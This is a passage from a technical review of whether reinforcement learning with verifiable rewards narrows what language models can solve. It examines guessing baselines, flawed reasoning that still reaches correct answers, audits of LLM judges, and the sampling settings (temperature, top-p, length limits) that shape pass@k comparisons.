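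Higher accuracy explains part of this fall, since correct responses all give the same answer. If a model's wrong responses are spread evenly over ten answers, raising its accuracy from 50% to 80% lowers the entropy from 1.84 to 0.96, even though the wrong answers are as varied as before.

*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) avoids this problem by grouping questions by difficulty. For two small Qwen2.5 models, with 256 responses per question, answer entropy fell after RLVR at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model never or almost never got right. Those questions had hardly any correct responses to concentrate on, so the trained models' responses must have concentrated on wrong answers.

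Song and colleagues found the same narrowing during training. Over the course of an RL run, the model produced fewer distinct answers than the starting model did in an equal number of samples, even on questions for which the run had not yet found a correct answer. GRPO provides no learning signal on a question when every response is wrong, so they conclude that the loss of variety spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones. The count includes early stages of training, when the model was still close to its starting point, so the finished model's answers are probably less varied than those counted over the whole run.

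It is therefore fairly well established that RL-trained models give fewer different wrong answers, but it is much less clear whether this causes the crossover. A base model's answers may vary more because it tries more genuine approaches, some of which work, and losing those would be a real loss of coverage.

Some results also count against the luck explanation. Luck should favour the base model most on multiple-choice questions, where the right option is one of only four. But in the experiments by Le and colleagues, all four models scored higher on GPQA-Diamond at k = 32 after GRPO training than before. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) likewise reports that its RL-trained models stayed ahead of their distilled starting models on AIME24 and AIME25 at every k tested, up to 64.

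Crossovers can also appear at values of k where blind guessing adds very little. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model solved 36.7% of the 30 problems on AIME 2026 at k = 32. One RL-trained version tied with it, and two others scored 30.0% and 26.7%, which is two and three fewer problems. Uniform guessing on all 30 problems would add less than one problem at that k. With only 32 samples per problem, though, gaps this small could easily be noise.

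### The replies of Yue and colleagues

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues, among other replies to the charge of guessing, that base models find correct answers at realistic budgets of 128 or 1,024 samples. These budgets are realistic to run, but a realistic budget can still be large compared with the number of possible answers. In the AceReason-Nemotron dispute, the starting model needed 5,120 samples to solve the last of the four AIME24 problems. Uniform guessing would find the answer within that many attempts 99.4% of the time, so that success alone is weak evidence of the model's ability.

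Yue and colleagues also reply to an extreme version of the objection, that random typing would solve every problem if k were large enough. They agree that tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary would eventually spell out a correct solution, but say this would take an astronomical number of attempts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the probability of typing a particular 1,000-token solution is 1 in 10^5,000, so random typing is irrelevant at k = 1,024. Guessing an answer is far easier, because a language model already writes fluent text that ends in a whole number of about the right size, and it only has to match one of a thousand possible values.

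Their best reply is an experiment in which the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model answered the 30 AIME24 problems directly, without written reasoning. They sampled its answers "multiple times" and removed a problem as guessable if the model got it right at a low but non-zero rate (they give under 5% as an example). The 18 remaining problems were those the model often got right, which are probably easy enough to solve properly, and those it never got right. On these, the pass@k curves of the base model and its RL-trained version showed a similar trend to the curves on the full set.

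The filter disadvantages the base model, because it removes problems that the base model can guess but keeps any that only the trained model can guess. A crossover that remains after filtering is therefore harder to attribute to the base model's luck. But the filter removed 12 of the 30 problems, which suggests that the worry about guessing on AIME was justified.

Removing problems that a model answers correctly at least once in 100 direct answers, given without written reasoning, can miss some guessable problems. If direct guesses at a problem succeed 0.1% of the time, all 100 will be wrong about 90% of the time, and the problem will stay in the set. If the model guesses at the same rate when it writes out its reasoning, it will then have a 64% chance of guessing the answer at least once at k = 1,024.

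The filter has a more serious gap when a model guesses after partial reasoning. If a model works out that the answer must be a multiple of 25, gets stuck and picks one of the 40 candidates, it will be right 2.5% of the time, although the same model might never guess the answer when answering directly. The filter can also remove a problem that the model can really solve, because the model may do a short calculation correctly without writing it down. Yue and colleagues call the method heuristic and also read some of the surviving solutions by hand, which is a more direct check.

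The filtered set also has only 18 problems, so each is worth 5.6 points. The full set had only four problems that one model solved and the other didn't, and removing problems can't increase that number unless the models are sampled again. The crossover doesn't obviously depend on guessable problems, but the experiment has too few problems to show that the remaining gap is real.

### Keeping guesses out of the score

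Yue and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions, which are the easiest to guess, from their visual reasoning tests, and the pass@k curves of the base and reinforcement-learned models still crossed. Removing these questions makes the test smaller, and its scores can no longer be compared with published scores on the full benchmark. Some open questions can also be guessed because they have few plausible answers, such as a question that asks how many triangles are in a diagram.

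Other researchers limit k. Le and colleagues stop at k = 32, arguing that a larger k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the correct answer by luck, adds noise and makes it harder to tell models apart. This limit keeps the uniform baseline at 3% on AIME. It doesn't help with four-option questions such as those in GPQA-Diamond, for which they also report pass@32, because the baseline there is already 90% at k = 8. A sensible limit depends on the number of possible answers. Keeping the uniform baseline below 5% would allow k up to 51 on AIME but only k = 1 with 30 possible answers, and four-option questions would exceed 5% even at k = 1.

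A low limit on k can also hide the disputed crossovers, many of which occur at larger k. A problem that a model solves in 1% of its responses has a pass@32 of 28%, and one that it solves in 0.1% has a pass@32 of 3%. In the results of Le and colleagues, the model trained with ordinary GRPO beats its starting model in all 24 comparisons at k = 32 (four models on six benchmarks). These results alone would suggest that there is no crossover. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) uses k = 128 on AIME and AMC, another set of competition problems, on the grounds that hard benchmarks need a larger k to reveal how much of the solution space a method can reach, but it stops at k = 16 on MATH and a programming benchmark.

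*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) offers some support for the claim that guessing makes models harder to tell apart. Its RL-trained model led its starting model on AIME25 by 8.3 points at k = 8 but by only 1.2 points at k = 128, and the paper attributes the narrowing lead to AIME's limited range of answers. On a programming benchmark, where a guess is very unlikely to pass the tests, the lead was still 5 points at k = 128.

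However, uniform guessing can't explain such a large decline. If both models had a 12% chance of guessing the answer to each problem they couldn't solve, a lead of 8.3 points would shrink only to 7.3. Either the models' guesses were much better than random, or the starting model solved more problems properly once it had more attempts.

Testers could also measure the guessing baseline instead of assuming it, by marking the same responses against a shuffled key that pairs each AIME problem with another problem's answer. Any matches would be accidental and would reflect how each model actually spreads its answers. If the base model scored well above the trained one on the shuffled key, luck would be a plausible cause of the crossover. If both scored near zero, blind luck could be ruled out, but educated guesses based on partial reasoning could not.

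## Correct answers reached by wrong reasoning

A model can make a mistake partway through a problem and still reach the right number if a second mistake cancels the first. The chance baseline is little help in estimating how often this happens, because the model isn't picking from a list of possible answers. An answer-only checker gives these solutions full credit. If they make up a larger share of the base model's rare successes than of the RL-trained model's, the base model's lead at large k overstates what it can work out.

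A correct answer can come from wrong reasoning, so someone has to examine the reasoning too. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions themselves and concluded that the base model had mostly reached its correct answers by sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, had a second language model mark the solutions and concluded that many of the correct answers to hard problems came from wrong reasoning.

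### Guesses, cancelling mistakes and skipped steps

Wen and colleagues print several correct answers that Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, gave to competition problems. One problem, from AIME 2025, asks about the points where a parabola crosses a sawtooth graph. The model wrote a Python program, added that "the output of this code is 259", and gave 259 as its answer, which is correct. But the model only writes text, so it couldn't have run the program, and the program solves the wrong equation. Nothing in the response leads to 259, so the answer was a guess.

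In a flawed derivation, the steps lead to the answer but some of them are wrong. An AIME 2024 problem concerns rhombuses centred on the origin whose corners all lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1. It asks for the greatest number that is less than the squared diagonal BD² for every such rhombus. The base model assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would give the wrong answer, BD² = 960. It then put the point (a/2, a/2) on the curve, where a is the length of the diagonal, although the square's corner is at (a/(2√2), a/(2√2)). This second mistake halved the result to 480, the correct answer.

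Another AIME 2024 problem gives each vertex of a regular octagon a random colour, red or blue. It asks for the chance that some rotation moves every blue vertex to a place where a red one had been. The model sorted the 256 colourings by their number of blue vertices and counted those that work:

| Blue vertices | Correct count | Model's count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 28 | 20 |
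| 3 | 56 | 40 |
| 4 | 22 | 46 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The three wrong counts are off by −8, −16 and +24, which cancel out. The text alone can't show whether the model was lucky or remembered the answer and adjusted its working to match.

Other responses omit a step that a careful reader can fill in. These solutions are sound but incomplete, and whether they deserve credit is a matter of judgement.

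### Aimeville and the digit grid

Yue and colleagues print two responses from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model to show that base models can reason. They picked both responses by hand from 2,048 samples on the hardest AIME24 problems and label both correct.

The first problem is about Aimeville, a town of 900 residents. Of these, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own a set of golf clubs, 562 own a garden spade, and all 900 own a bag of candy hearts. If 437 residents own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, how many own all four?

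For a valid derivation, let w be the number of residents who own exactly one thing and x the number who own all four. Counting residents gives w + 437 + 234 + x = 900, so w + x = 229. Counting possessions gives w + 2 × 437 + 3 × 234 + 4x = 195 + 367 + 562 + 900 = 2024, so w + 4x = 448. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 3x = 219, so x = 73.

The model used an equivalent shortcut. Adding up the four groups of owners counts a resident with two things once too often, a resident with three things twice too often, and a resident with four things three times too often. Hence 900 = 2024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x. On its first attempt the model had this equation but added up the possessions as 1717, which gave 3x = −88. Its second attempt ended in "900 = 1924". On the third it returned to the right equation, with two wrong numbers in it:

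- correct: 900 = 2024 − 905 − 3x = 1119 − 3x
- model: 900 = 1924 − 805 − 3x = 1119 − 3x

Both wrong numbers are 100 too small, so the errors cancel in the subtraction and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. Both numbers had already appeared in equations the model had abandoned. With only the first error, it would have found 3x = 119, which doesn't give a whole number of residents.

The equation is right, which is some evidence that the model knows the method. But the two slips make the chain of thought incorrect, and the people who selected the response either missed them or excused them.

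Their other example asks for the number of ways to put a digit in each cell of a grid with two rows and three columns, so that the two three-digit numbers reading across add up to 999 and the three two-digit numbers reading down add up to 99. With a, b, c in the top row and d, e, f below, the model wrote, without giving a reason, that the first condition implies a + d = 9, b + e = 9 and c + f = 9. The missing step is short. The sum c + f must end in 9, and two digits can't add up to 19, so c + f = 9. Nothing carries over, so the same argument applies to the next column. The rest of the model's working is complete. The second condition becomes 9(a + b + c) + 27 = 99, so a + b + c = 8, and three digits can add up to 8 in C(10, 2) = 45 ways.

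In the comparison of solved sets, the trained model also solved both of these problems, so neither example bears directly on the dispute over coverage. The base model's advantage in that comparison comes from four other problems, for which Yue and colleagues print no solutions.

### Reading the rare successes

Yue and colleagues also checked solutions more systematically. For each model, they took the problems it solved in fewer than 5% of its samples and read every response with the right answer to see whether at least one had a correct chain of thought.

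| Benchmark | Base or starting model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, after removing guessable problems | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Visual reasoning | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

The base model solved seven such problems on AIME24, but one was set aside because the model's reasoning skipped steps and could not be judged correct or incorrect.

Requiring at least one valid chain of reasoning per problem is appropriate for measuring coverage, or how many problems a model can solve at all, because flawed solutions to a problem don't cancel a valid one. The requirement doesn't measure how well a model usually reasons, since a model could meet it with valid reasoning behind only 2% of its correct answers.

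Taken at face value, the table is evidence against the idea that bad reasoning explains the crossover, because the base model would still lead if problems without a valid chain of reasoning were excluded. The base model would lose one problem on GSM8K and one or two on AIME24, while the trained model would lose two on each.

But six problems are too few to establish much. An exact 95% interval for the true rate is 36% to nearly 100% for a sample result of 5 out of 6, and 22% to 96% for 4 out of 6. The GSM8K samples are larger, but GSM8K consists of grade-school problems, and the argument is mostly about hard ones. A reader's mistakes can also let a problem meet the standard. A problem with a success rate just under 5% yields about 50 right answers in 1,024 samples. If all 50 were flawed and the reader missed the flaw one time in 50, the problem would still pass 64% of the time. The Aimeville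 response shows that readers did sometimes overlook flaws, or at least excuse them.

### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues wanted a measure that they could apply to every sample. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a sample as a success only if both its final answer and its chain of thought are correct. They keep the standard estimator but replace c, the number of right answers among n responses, with D, the number of right answers that also have sound reasoning:

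CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − D, K) / C(n, K).

Suppose a model samples n = 100 solutions, of which c = 4 reach the right answer and D = 1 does so with sound reasoning. Ordinary pass@50 is then 0.94, while CoT-Pass@50 is 0.50. At K = 100 both are 1, since one sound solution is enough. Another measure is D/c, the share of right answers that have sound reasoning behind them, which is 0.25 here.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which another group had trained from it by RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model prompted to analyse each solution step by step, list any errors and give a final yes or no. It judged each solution three times, and they report results for accepting a solution if any, a majority or all of the judgments are favourable.

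On ordinary pass@K, the researchers found the same crossover as Yue and colleagues. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. By the same metric, the models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model also produced sound solutions to most problems when it had enough attempts. The researchers suggest that these problems were easy or already in its training data. The trained model showed no gain on Minerva, which has many physics problems and free-form answers. The researchers attribute this to the model having been trained only on mathematics problems with integer answers.

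CoT-Pass@K reversed the conclusion on two of the five benchmarks, and those two have only 30 problems each. In 2025, Wen and colleagues presented this as resolving the paradox, which they blamed on pass@K itself. However, in the conference version of the same paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also compared Skywork-OR1-Math-7B with the distilled model from which its developers had trained it. They found no distinct gap at large K on either AIME exam, even on CoT-Pass@K. They suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what RLVR with answer-only rewards could teach it.

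Programming should be free of the problem of correct answers reached by wrong reasoning, since flawed code rarely passes a good set of unit tests. Yue and colleagues reported crossovers there too, but Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its distilled starting model on most versions of LiveCodeBench, and Skywork-OR1-7B did the same on version 6, for K up to 1,024. Who grades the reasoning doesn't explain this disagreement, which probably comes from differences in the models and their training.

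### Whether training makes the reasoning sounder

Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why GRPO, which rewards only answers, should improve reasoning. They assume that a sound chain of thought leads to the right answer with probability α and an unsound one with a smaller probability β. If a share s of the chains are sound and the group of samples is large, a sound chain receives an average advantage of (1 − s)(α − β)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and an unsound one receives −s(α − β)/σ. The first is positive and the second negative, so training makes sound chains more common. The result covers only the training problems, and they acknowledge that it fails wherever unsound reasoning reaches right answers more often than sound reasoning does. It is also compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues, because training can make sound chains more common on a problem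 without making them possible where the base model could produce none.

They also repeated the DAPO training and had the judge mark solutions during the run. D/c, the share of correct answers whose reasoning the judge accepted, rose steadily, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 steps. But after 400 steps, on training problems that the model now answered correctly almost every time, the median D/c was only about 0.7, so the judge still rejected the reasoning behind about three in ten correct answers on a typical problem. GRPO can't correct this reasoning when every answer in a group is right, because such a group provides no training signal.

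In a test that relied less on the judge, Wen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the base model on written solutions from different stages of training and evaluated the copies on AIME. Copies trained on later solutions scored higher, and a copy trained on the finished model's solutions matched that model's pass@1. Even late solutions that the judge had marked as flawed led to higher scores than early solutions did. This is decent evidence that the solutions improved in some way that matters, though a copy may learn good habits, such as writing out more steps, from a solution that contains errors.

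Two smaller studies point in opposite directions. Both trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, asked GPT-4o to label errors in the solutions, and found that training reduced them on problems that both models answered correctly. They call this a gain in coherence, meaning an absence of detectable errors in the steps, and warn that it doesn't amount to a valid proof. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found that training on answers alone raised accuracy from 33% to 54%, while the share of logically well-formed solutions fell from 56% to 40%. That share comes from 45 problems, so the fall is about 7 problems and could be chance. (They also report a "CoT-Pass@1" that measures answer accuracy only, so readers should not compare it with the figures of Wen and colleagues.)

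### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge that is right about most samples can still wrongly credit a model with solving a problem at large K, because each additional sample is another chance to accept flawed reasoning. Suppose a model never solves a problem soundly but reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 1% of its samples, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of those. Each sample then has a 0.05% chance of counting as a sound solution. At K = 1,024, the chance that at least one sample is counted as sound is about 40%.

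Marking each solution three times helps if the judge's mistakes are independent of each other:

| Rule | Flawed solutions accepted | Chance that the problem passes at K = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 5% | 40% |
| Any of three | 14% | 77% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 0.1% |

Wen and colleagues make this argument for the strictest rule, and it is correct but incomplete, because the three judgments come from the same model reading the same text. If the model misses a subtle flaw once, it will probably miss it again, and in the worst case all three rules give the same 40%.

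They also report that, in every difficult case they checked by hand, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. This standard is easy to meet, because whenever the three judgments disagree, the "any" rule accepts and the "all" rule rejects, so one of them must be right.

Wrongful acceptances can help the trained model just as easily as the base model, so they don't necessarily make the AIME result a cautious one. Suppose that both models reach the correct answer to a problem only by flawed reasoning, the base model in 1% of samples and the trained model in 50%. Ordinary pass@1024 is practically 100% for both, and CoT-Pass@1024 should be 0% for both. With a judge that accepts 5% of flawed solutions, however, the base model scores 40% on CoT-Pass@1024 and the trained model scores 100%.

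A filter that discards correct answers at random moves a crossover to a larger K. If it keeps a share r of each model's correct answers, every success rate is multiplied by r, and a model needs about 1/r times as many samples to reach the same score. With r = 0.1, a crossover at K = 100 would move to about K = 1,000, close to the edge of the range that Wen and colleagues tested. With r = 0.5, it would move only to K = 200 and would still be visible. A useful control would discard correct answers at random, at the same rate for both models, and check whether the crossover on AIME still disappears.

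### An audit of the judge

Some researchers have hoped that better judges would solve this problem. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a survey of how models explore during RLVR, describes reasoning models as more precise and reliable evaluators of a chain of thought. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested three reasoning models as judges, including the one Wen and colleagues had used, with the original prompt and majority rule.

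They took 720 solutions with right answers from two newer models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and damaged copies of them with four simple text edits. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the working and left the final answer alone. Another deleted the last quarter of the working and put the answer back at the end. A third changed only the final answer, and a fourth changed the final answer and every appearance of it in the working.

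The original judge accepted 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of those with a changed number. The other two judges, DeepSeek V4-Flash and Qwen3.6, accepted 93% and 98% of both kinds, respectively. Deleting the last quarter of a solution also made little difference. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected far more solutions only when the final answer was wrong, and they were more willing to accept a wrong answer if the working agreed with it. The original judge accepted most solutions even when the final answer was wrong. This does not directly harm CoT-Pass@K, which checks the answer separately, but it suggests that the judge is poor at finding errors.

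The edits are a somewhat unfair test of whether a judge can spot bad reasoning. If one number changes in the middle of a long solution but the later steps use the correct value, the argument is intact apart from what amounts to a typing error, and a human marker might well let it pass. Reasoning models also tend to recheck their work near the end, so the last quarter of a solution may contain nothing essential. The original judge did catch a different sort of mistake, the assumption that a rhombus is a square.

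A closer test would use solutions with right answers but invalid arguments. Taşaltı and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which Sun and colleagues built such solutions and found that frontier models accepted up to half of them as flawless. If a judge accepted half of them, the problem in the earlier example, with flawed successes in 1% of samples, would pass 99% of the time at K = 1,024. On responses that Samineni and colleagues had annotated by hand, GPT-4o identified the error type, or the absence of an error, with 57.8% accuracy. Half of those responses had no errors, so a judge that never reported an error would have been about 50% accurate.

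Taşaltı and colleagues also measured how much the judge changes the score. With Qwen3.6 as judge, the difference between pass@k and CoT-Pass@k averaged 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 points for the newer models. CoT-Pass@k therefore adds little for current models, but it substantially changes the scores of Qwen2.5, the family that Wen and colleagues studied. The judges may be rejecting gross failures in Qwen2.5's solutions, such as an answer attributed to a program that never ran.

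Some of the difference may come from the judge's token limit rather than from reasoning. A judgment cut off before its verdict counts as neither an approval nor a rejection, so a solution can miss a majority even if no judgment rejected it.

### Sound solutions that a judge rejects

Wrongful rejections are the more serious threat to the AIME result because they lower the score most for a model that rarely produces sound solutions. Suppose the base model solves a problem soundly in 0.2% of its samples, so its true score is 87% at K = 1,024. If the judge rejects 70% of these solutions because they are messy, the score drops to 46%. A trained model that solves the same problem soundly in 5% of its samples would still score almost 100%, even if the judge rejected the same share of its solutions.

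Base models write messily, and the judge's prompt lists missing steps and incomplete justification among the errors to look for, so the digit-grid solution could fail even though its argument is sound. Samineni and colleagues used a stricter prompt. In one of its examples, a buyer pays 54,000 dollars for 3,600 acorns, and the solution correctly gives the price as 15 dollars each. The prompt tells GPT-4o to label this as an error because the solution doesn't show the division.

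Wen and colleagues checked for wrongful rejections by reading solutions to problems where pass@K was small but positive and CoT-Pass@K was zero, since a single wrongful rejection could matter most there. They agreed with the judge. The AIME solutions they print support them, since the judge was right to reject the ones with the rhombus, the octagon and the unrun program. But they give examples rather than an error rate, so it is hard to say how much of the gap on AIME is real. An independent group could settle this by marking the solutions behind all the base model's right answers on the disputed problems, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Each exam has 30 problems and the model gets few right answers on the hard ones, so there might be only a few hundred solutions to mark.

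## How temperature and other sampling settings move the crossover

Pass@k would depend on how the tester draws the samples even with a perfect judge of reasoning. Testers choose a temperature, a cut-off for unlikely tokens, a length limit and a prompt, and each choice can change a model's success rate on a problem. Most comparisons give the base and RL-trained models identical settings, which can suit one model much better than the other.

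### Temperature and top-p

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, after dividing them by the temperature T:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

At temperature T = 1, the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. A lower temperature makes likely tokens more likely, and at T = 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy decoding). A higher temperature raises the probability of unlikely tokens.

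Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens altogether. The software keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen value, such as 0.95, and sets all the others to zero. (This value has nothing to do with the success rate p.)

Sampling settings can change pass@k even when the model stays the same. Suppose that a solution depends on one unusual token, which has a probability of 0.01 at T = 1 against a single alternative, and that everything else goes right. Pass@128 is then 1 − 0.99^128, or 72%. In a choice between two tokens, temperature raises the odds to the power 1/T, so at T = 0.6 the odds against the unusual token rise from 99:1 to about 2,100:1. Its probability falls to 0.047% and pass@128 to about 6%. With top-p at 0.95, the common token alone exceeds the threshold, so the unusual one is never sampled and pass@k is zero at every k.

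A higher temperature isn't always better, because a solution also needs many ordinary tokens. Suppose this one has 500 of them, each with a probability of 99.9% at T = 1, and the only alternative to each is a wrong token that would ruin the solution. Without top-p, the results are as follows.

| T | Unusual token chosen | All 500 ordinary tokens right | Whole solution right | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
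| 0.6 | 0.05% | 99.5% | 0.05% | 6% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 61% | 0.61% | 54% |
| 1.4 | 3.6% | 2.8% | 0.10% | 12% |

*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) defines a question's temperature profile as the curve of its success rate against temperature. Because the success rate depends on the sampling settings as well as the model, a claim that a model cannot solve a problem is incomplete unless it states those settings.

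### Why equal settings can be unequal

RLVR usually lowers the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities, so the trained model's responses vary less than the base model's at the same temperature. On AMC23 at T = 0.6, the RL-trained model that Yue and colleagues tested had an entropy of 0.22, less than half the base model's. *Entropy Regularization* (2026), a paper on supervised training, describes this as a difference in effective temperature, since sampling a sharpened model at T = 0.8 resembles sampling the original at a lower T. For example, if training raised every token probability to the power 1.5 and rescaled the results to sum to 1, the trained model at T = 0.6 would behave like the base model at T = 0.4.

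Top-p can turn a modest difference between two models' probabilities for a token into a complete inability of one model to sample it. Suppose that a solution needs a token to which the base model gives a probability of 20% and the trained model 10%, each against a single alternative. At T = 1 without top-p, both models have a pass@50 above 99%. With T = 0.6 and top-p = 0.95, applied in that order, the base model's token falls to 9%, but top-p keeps it, so the model's pass@50 is still 99%. The trained model's token falls to 2.5% and top-p removes it, so the trained model's pass@k is zero at every k.

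Under these two settings, a model choosing between two tokens never picks one whose probability at T = 1 is below about 15%. Yue and colleagues used these settings for their main comparison, and Yang used them throughout. But Yue and colleagues sampled at T = 1.0 when they trained their own models with the six RL algorithms, so a trained model could have produced some solutions during training that it could not produce in the test. It is hard to say how much this matters, because most problems have more than one route to the answer and excluding a single token rarely rules out all of them.

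### The best temperature changes with k

For Codex, the 2021 programming model, the best temperature was about 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) explains why the best temperature for a single problem cannot change with k. If p is the chance that one sample is correct, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which always increases with p, so the temperature that gives the highest p is best at every k. A whole benchmark's best temperature can still change with k, because the best temperature differs between problems and a large k gives more weight to the hard ones.

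In one of Jeong's examples, half the problems are easy, with a success rate of 0.60 − 0.30T at temperature T, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.25 + 0.15T. The best temperature between 0 and 1 is 0 at k = 1, 0.54 at k = 5 and 0.67 at k = 10. In another example, with fewer easy problems and hard problems that benefit more from higher temperatures, the best temperature falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.72 at k = 3. The rise with k is therefore a tendency that depends on the problems. Jeong's paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of real models.

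Newer measurements show that the best temperature varies by model. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025) measured the range of temperatures in which each of 13 models did best on MATH when its most common answer was taken as its final answer. The midpoints of those ranges ran from 0.3 to 1.1. According to Jeong, the study also found that the best temperature rose with the number of samples.

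Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, sampled four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2, with 1,024 responses per problem at each temperature above zero. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B solved 18 of the 30 problems at T = 0.6 and 22 when they pooled the responses from all temperatures. Pooling used about 12 times as many responses, so they also drew 13,312 responses at T = 0.7 alone. A GPT-5 judge that reviewed the reasoning found no valid solutions among these to problems that the first 1,024 had missed.

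There is fairly good evidence that sampling at one temperature can miss problems that the model would solve at another, but single cases prove little. In one worked example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the true success rate were 2 in 1,024 at both temperatures, about one in seven runs of 1,024 attempts would still have no successes.

### The two tests by Yue and colleagues

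In the main comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues sampled every model at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, with up to 16,384 tokens per response and no worked examples in the prompt. They also report two tests of whether the temperature caused the crossover.

One paper varied the temperature of both models. The base model got worse above T = 1.0, where its text became less coherent, while the RL-trained model stayed fairly stable. The paper concluded that T = 0.6 lets both models do their best. But a decline above 1.0 doesn't show whether 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 is best for either model, especially at large k.

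In the other test, Yue and colleagues kept the base model at T = 0.6 and raised the trained model's temperature until the two had about the same entropy. On AMC23 this took T = 0.9, which brought the trained model's entropy to 0.47. Its pass@k was slightly higher than at T = 0.6 but still below the base model's. They concluded that lower entropy contributes to the narrowing but doesn't fully account for it.

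The entropy test rules out the simplest form of the temperature objection, that RLVR only sharpened every next-token distribution by the same factor. If it had, raising the temperature would have turned the trained model back into the base model, and the two curves would have coincided. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by sharpening a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base. With greedy decoding, the sharpest setting, the base model scored 71.8% on MATH-500, compared with 84.4% for its RL-trained version. Power sampling, which favours whole responses to which the base model assigns high probability, raised the base model's score only to 73.5% and gave no consistent gain on AIME.

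The entropy test does not rule out a better temperature for the trained model. Yue and colleagues chose T = 0.9 to match the base model's entropy, but the temperature with the highest pass@k could be lower or higher, and it could differ between k = 8 and k = 1,024. Entropy is also an average over tokens, so two models can have the same entropy even if one varies its method and the other varies only its wording. The base model stayed at T = 0.6, and a full temperature search might raise its curve as well, so the crossover could move in either direction.

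### What happened when others changed the decoding

Zhang and colleagues tried three temperatures for their RL-trained model on 120 AIME problems. The base model had a pass@256 of 61.6% at T = 0.6.

| RL-trained model's T | pass@256 | Difference from base model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 58.3% | −3.4 points |
| 0.6 | 61.4% | −0.2 points |
| 0.8 | 59.1% | −2.5 points |

A tester would have reported a visible loss for the trained model at T = 0.4 or 0.8 and a tie at 0.6. The trained model did not come out ahead at any setting. But these differences amount to at most four of the 120 problems, and with that many problems the worst-case margin of error is about 6 points, even with 512 responses per problem. Zhang and colleagues also did not vary the base model's temperature.

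Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared Polaris-4B-Preview, an RL-trained model, with its starting model, Qwen3-4B, in a mode that produces long reasoning. They ran Polaris at T = 1.4 with a limit of 96,000 tokens, as its developers advise. On AIME 2025, Polaris stayed ahead at every k up to 128, so there was no crossover. The starting model caught up when they pooled its responses over temperatures from 0 to 1.4, and each model then missed three problems.

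Here the trained model did well at a temperature far above the usual 0.6, which fits a remark in *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) that RL-trained models often score better at higher temperatures. The tie is less informative because Polaris had 128 attempts per problem at one temperature, while the starting model had 128 at each of many temperatures, or about 14 times as many in total if the temperatures rose in steps of 0.1. A fair comparison would have pooled each model's responses across temperatures and given both models the same total number of attempts.

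Zhang and colleagues raised coverage further with a more elaborate change to the decoding. They ran the base and RL-trained models side by side and generated the response from the base model, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top-ranked tokens differed. At those positions they inserted the trained model's token. This hybrid had a pass@1 of 19.0%, close to the trained model's 19.8%, and a pass@256 of 67.5%. Its pass@256 was 6.1 points higher than the trained model's (95% interval 0.8 to 11.0 points), but its lead over the base model could be chance.

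The hybrid needs both models at every step, so its score doesn't show that the trained model had kept the missing coverage. But it does show that many of the token choices that improve accuracy can be used without losing as much variety as the trained model does.

### Length limits

A response that reaches the token limit before giving an answer counts as wrong, and base and trained models reach it at different rates. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its distilled starting model on the same 1,000 problems under three token limits.

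| Token limit | Starting model's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Lead at the largest k | Curves cross at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | 0.5 (k = 64) | no crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | k = 27 |
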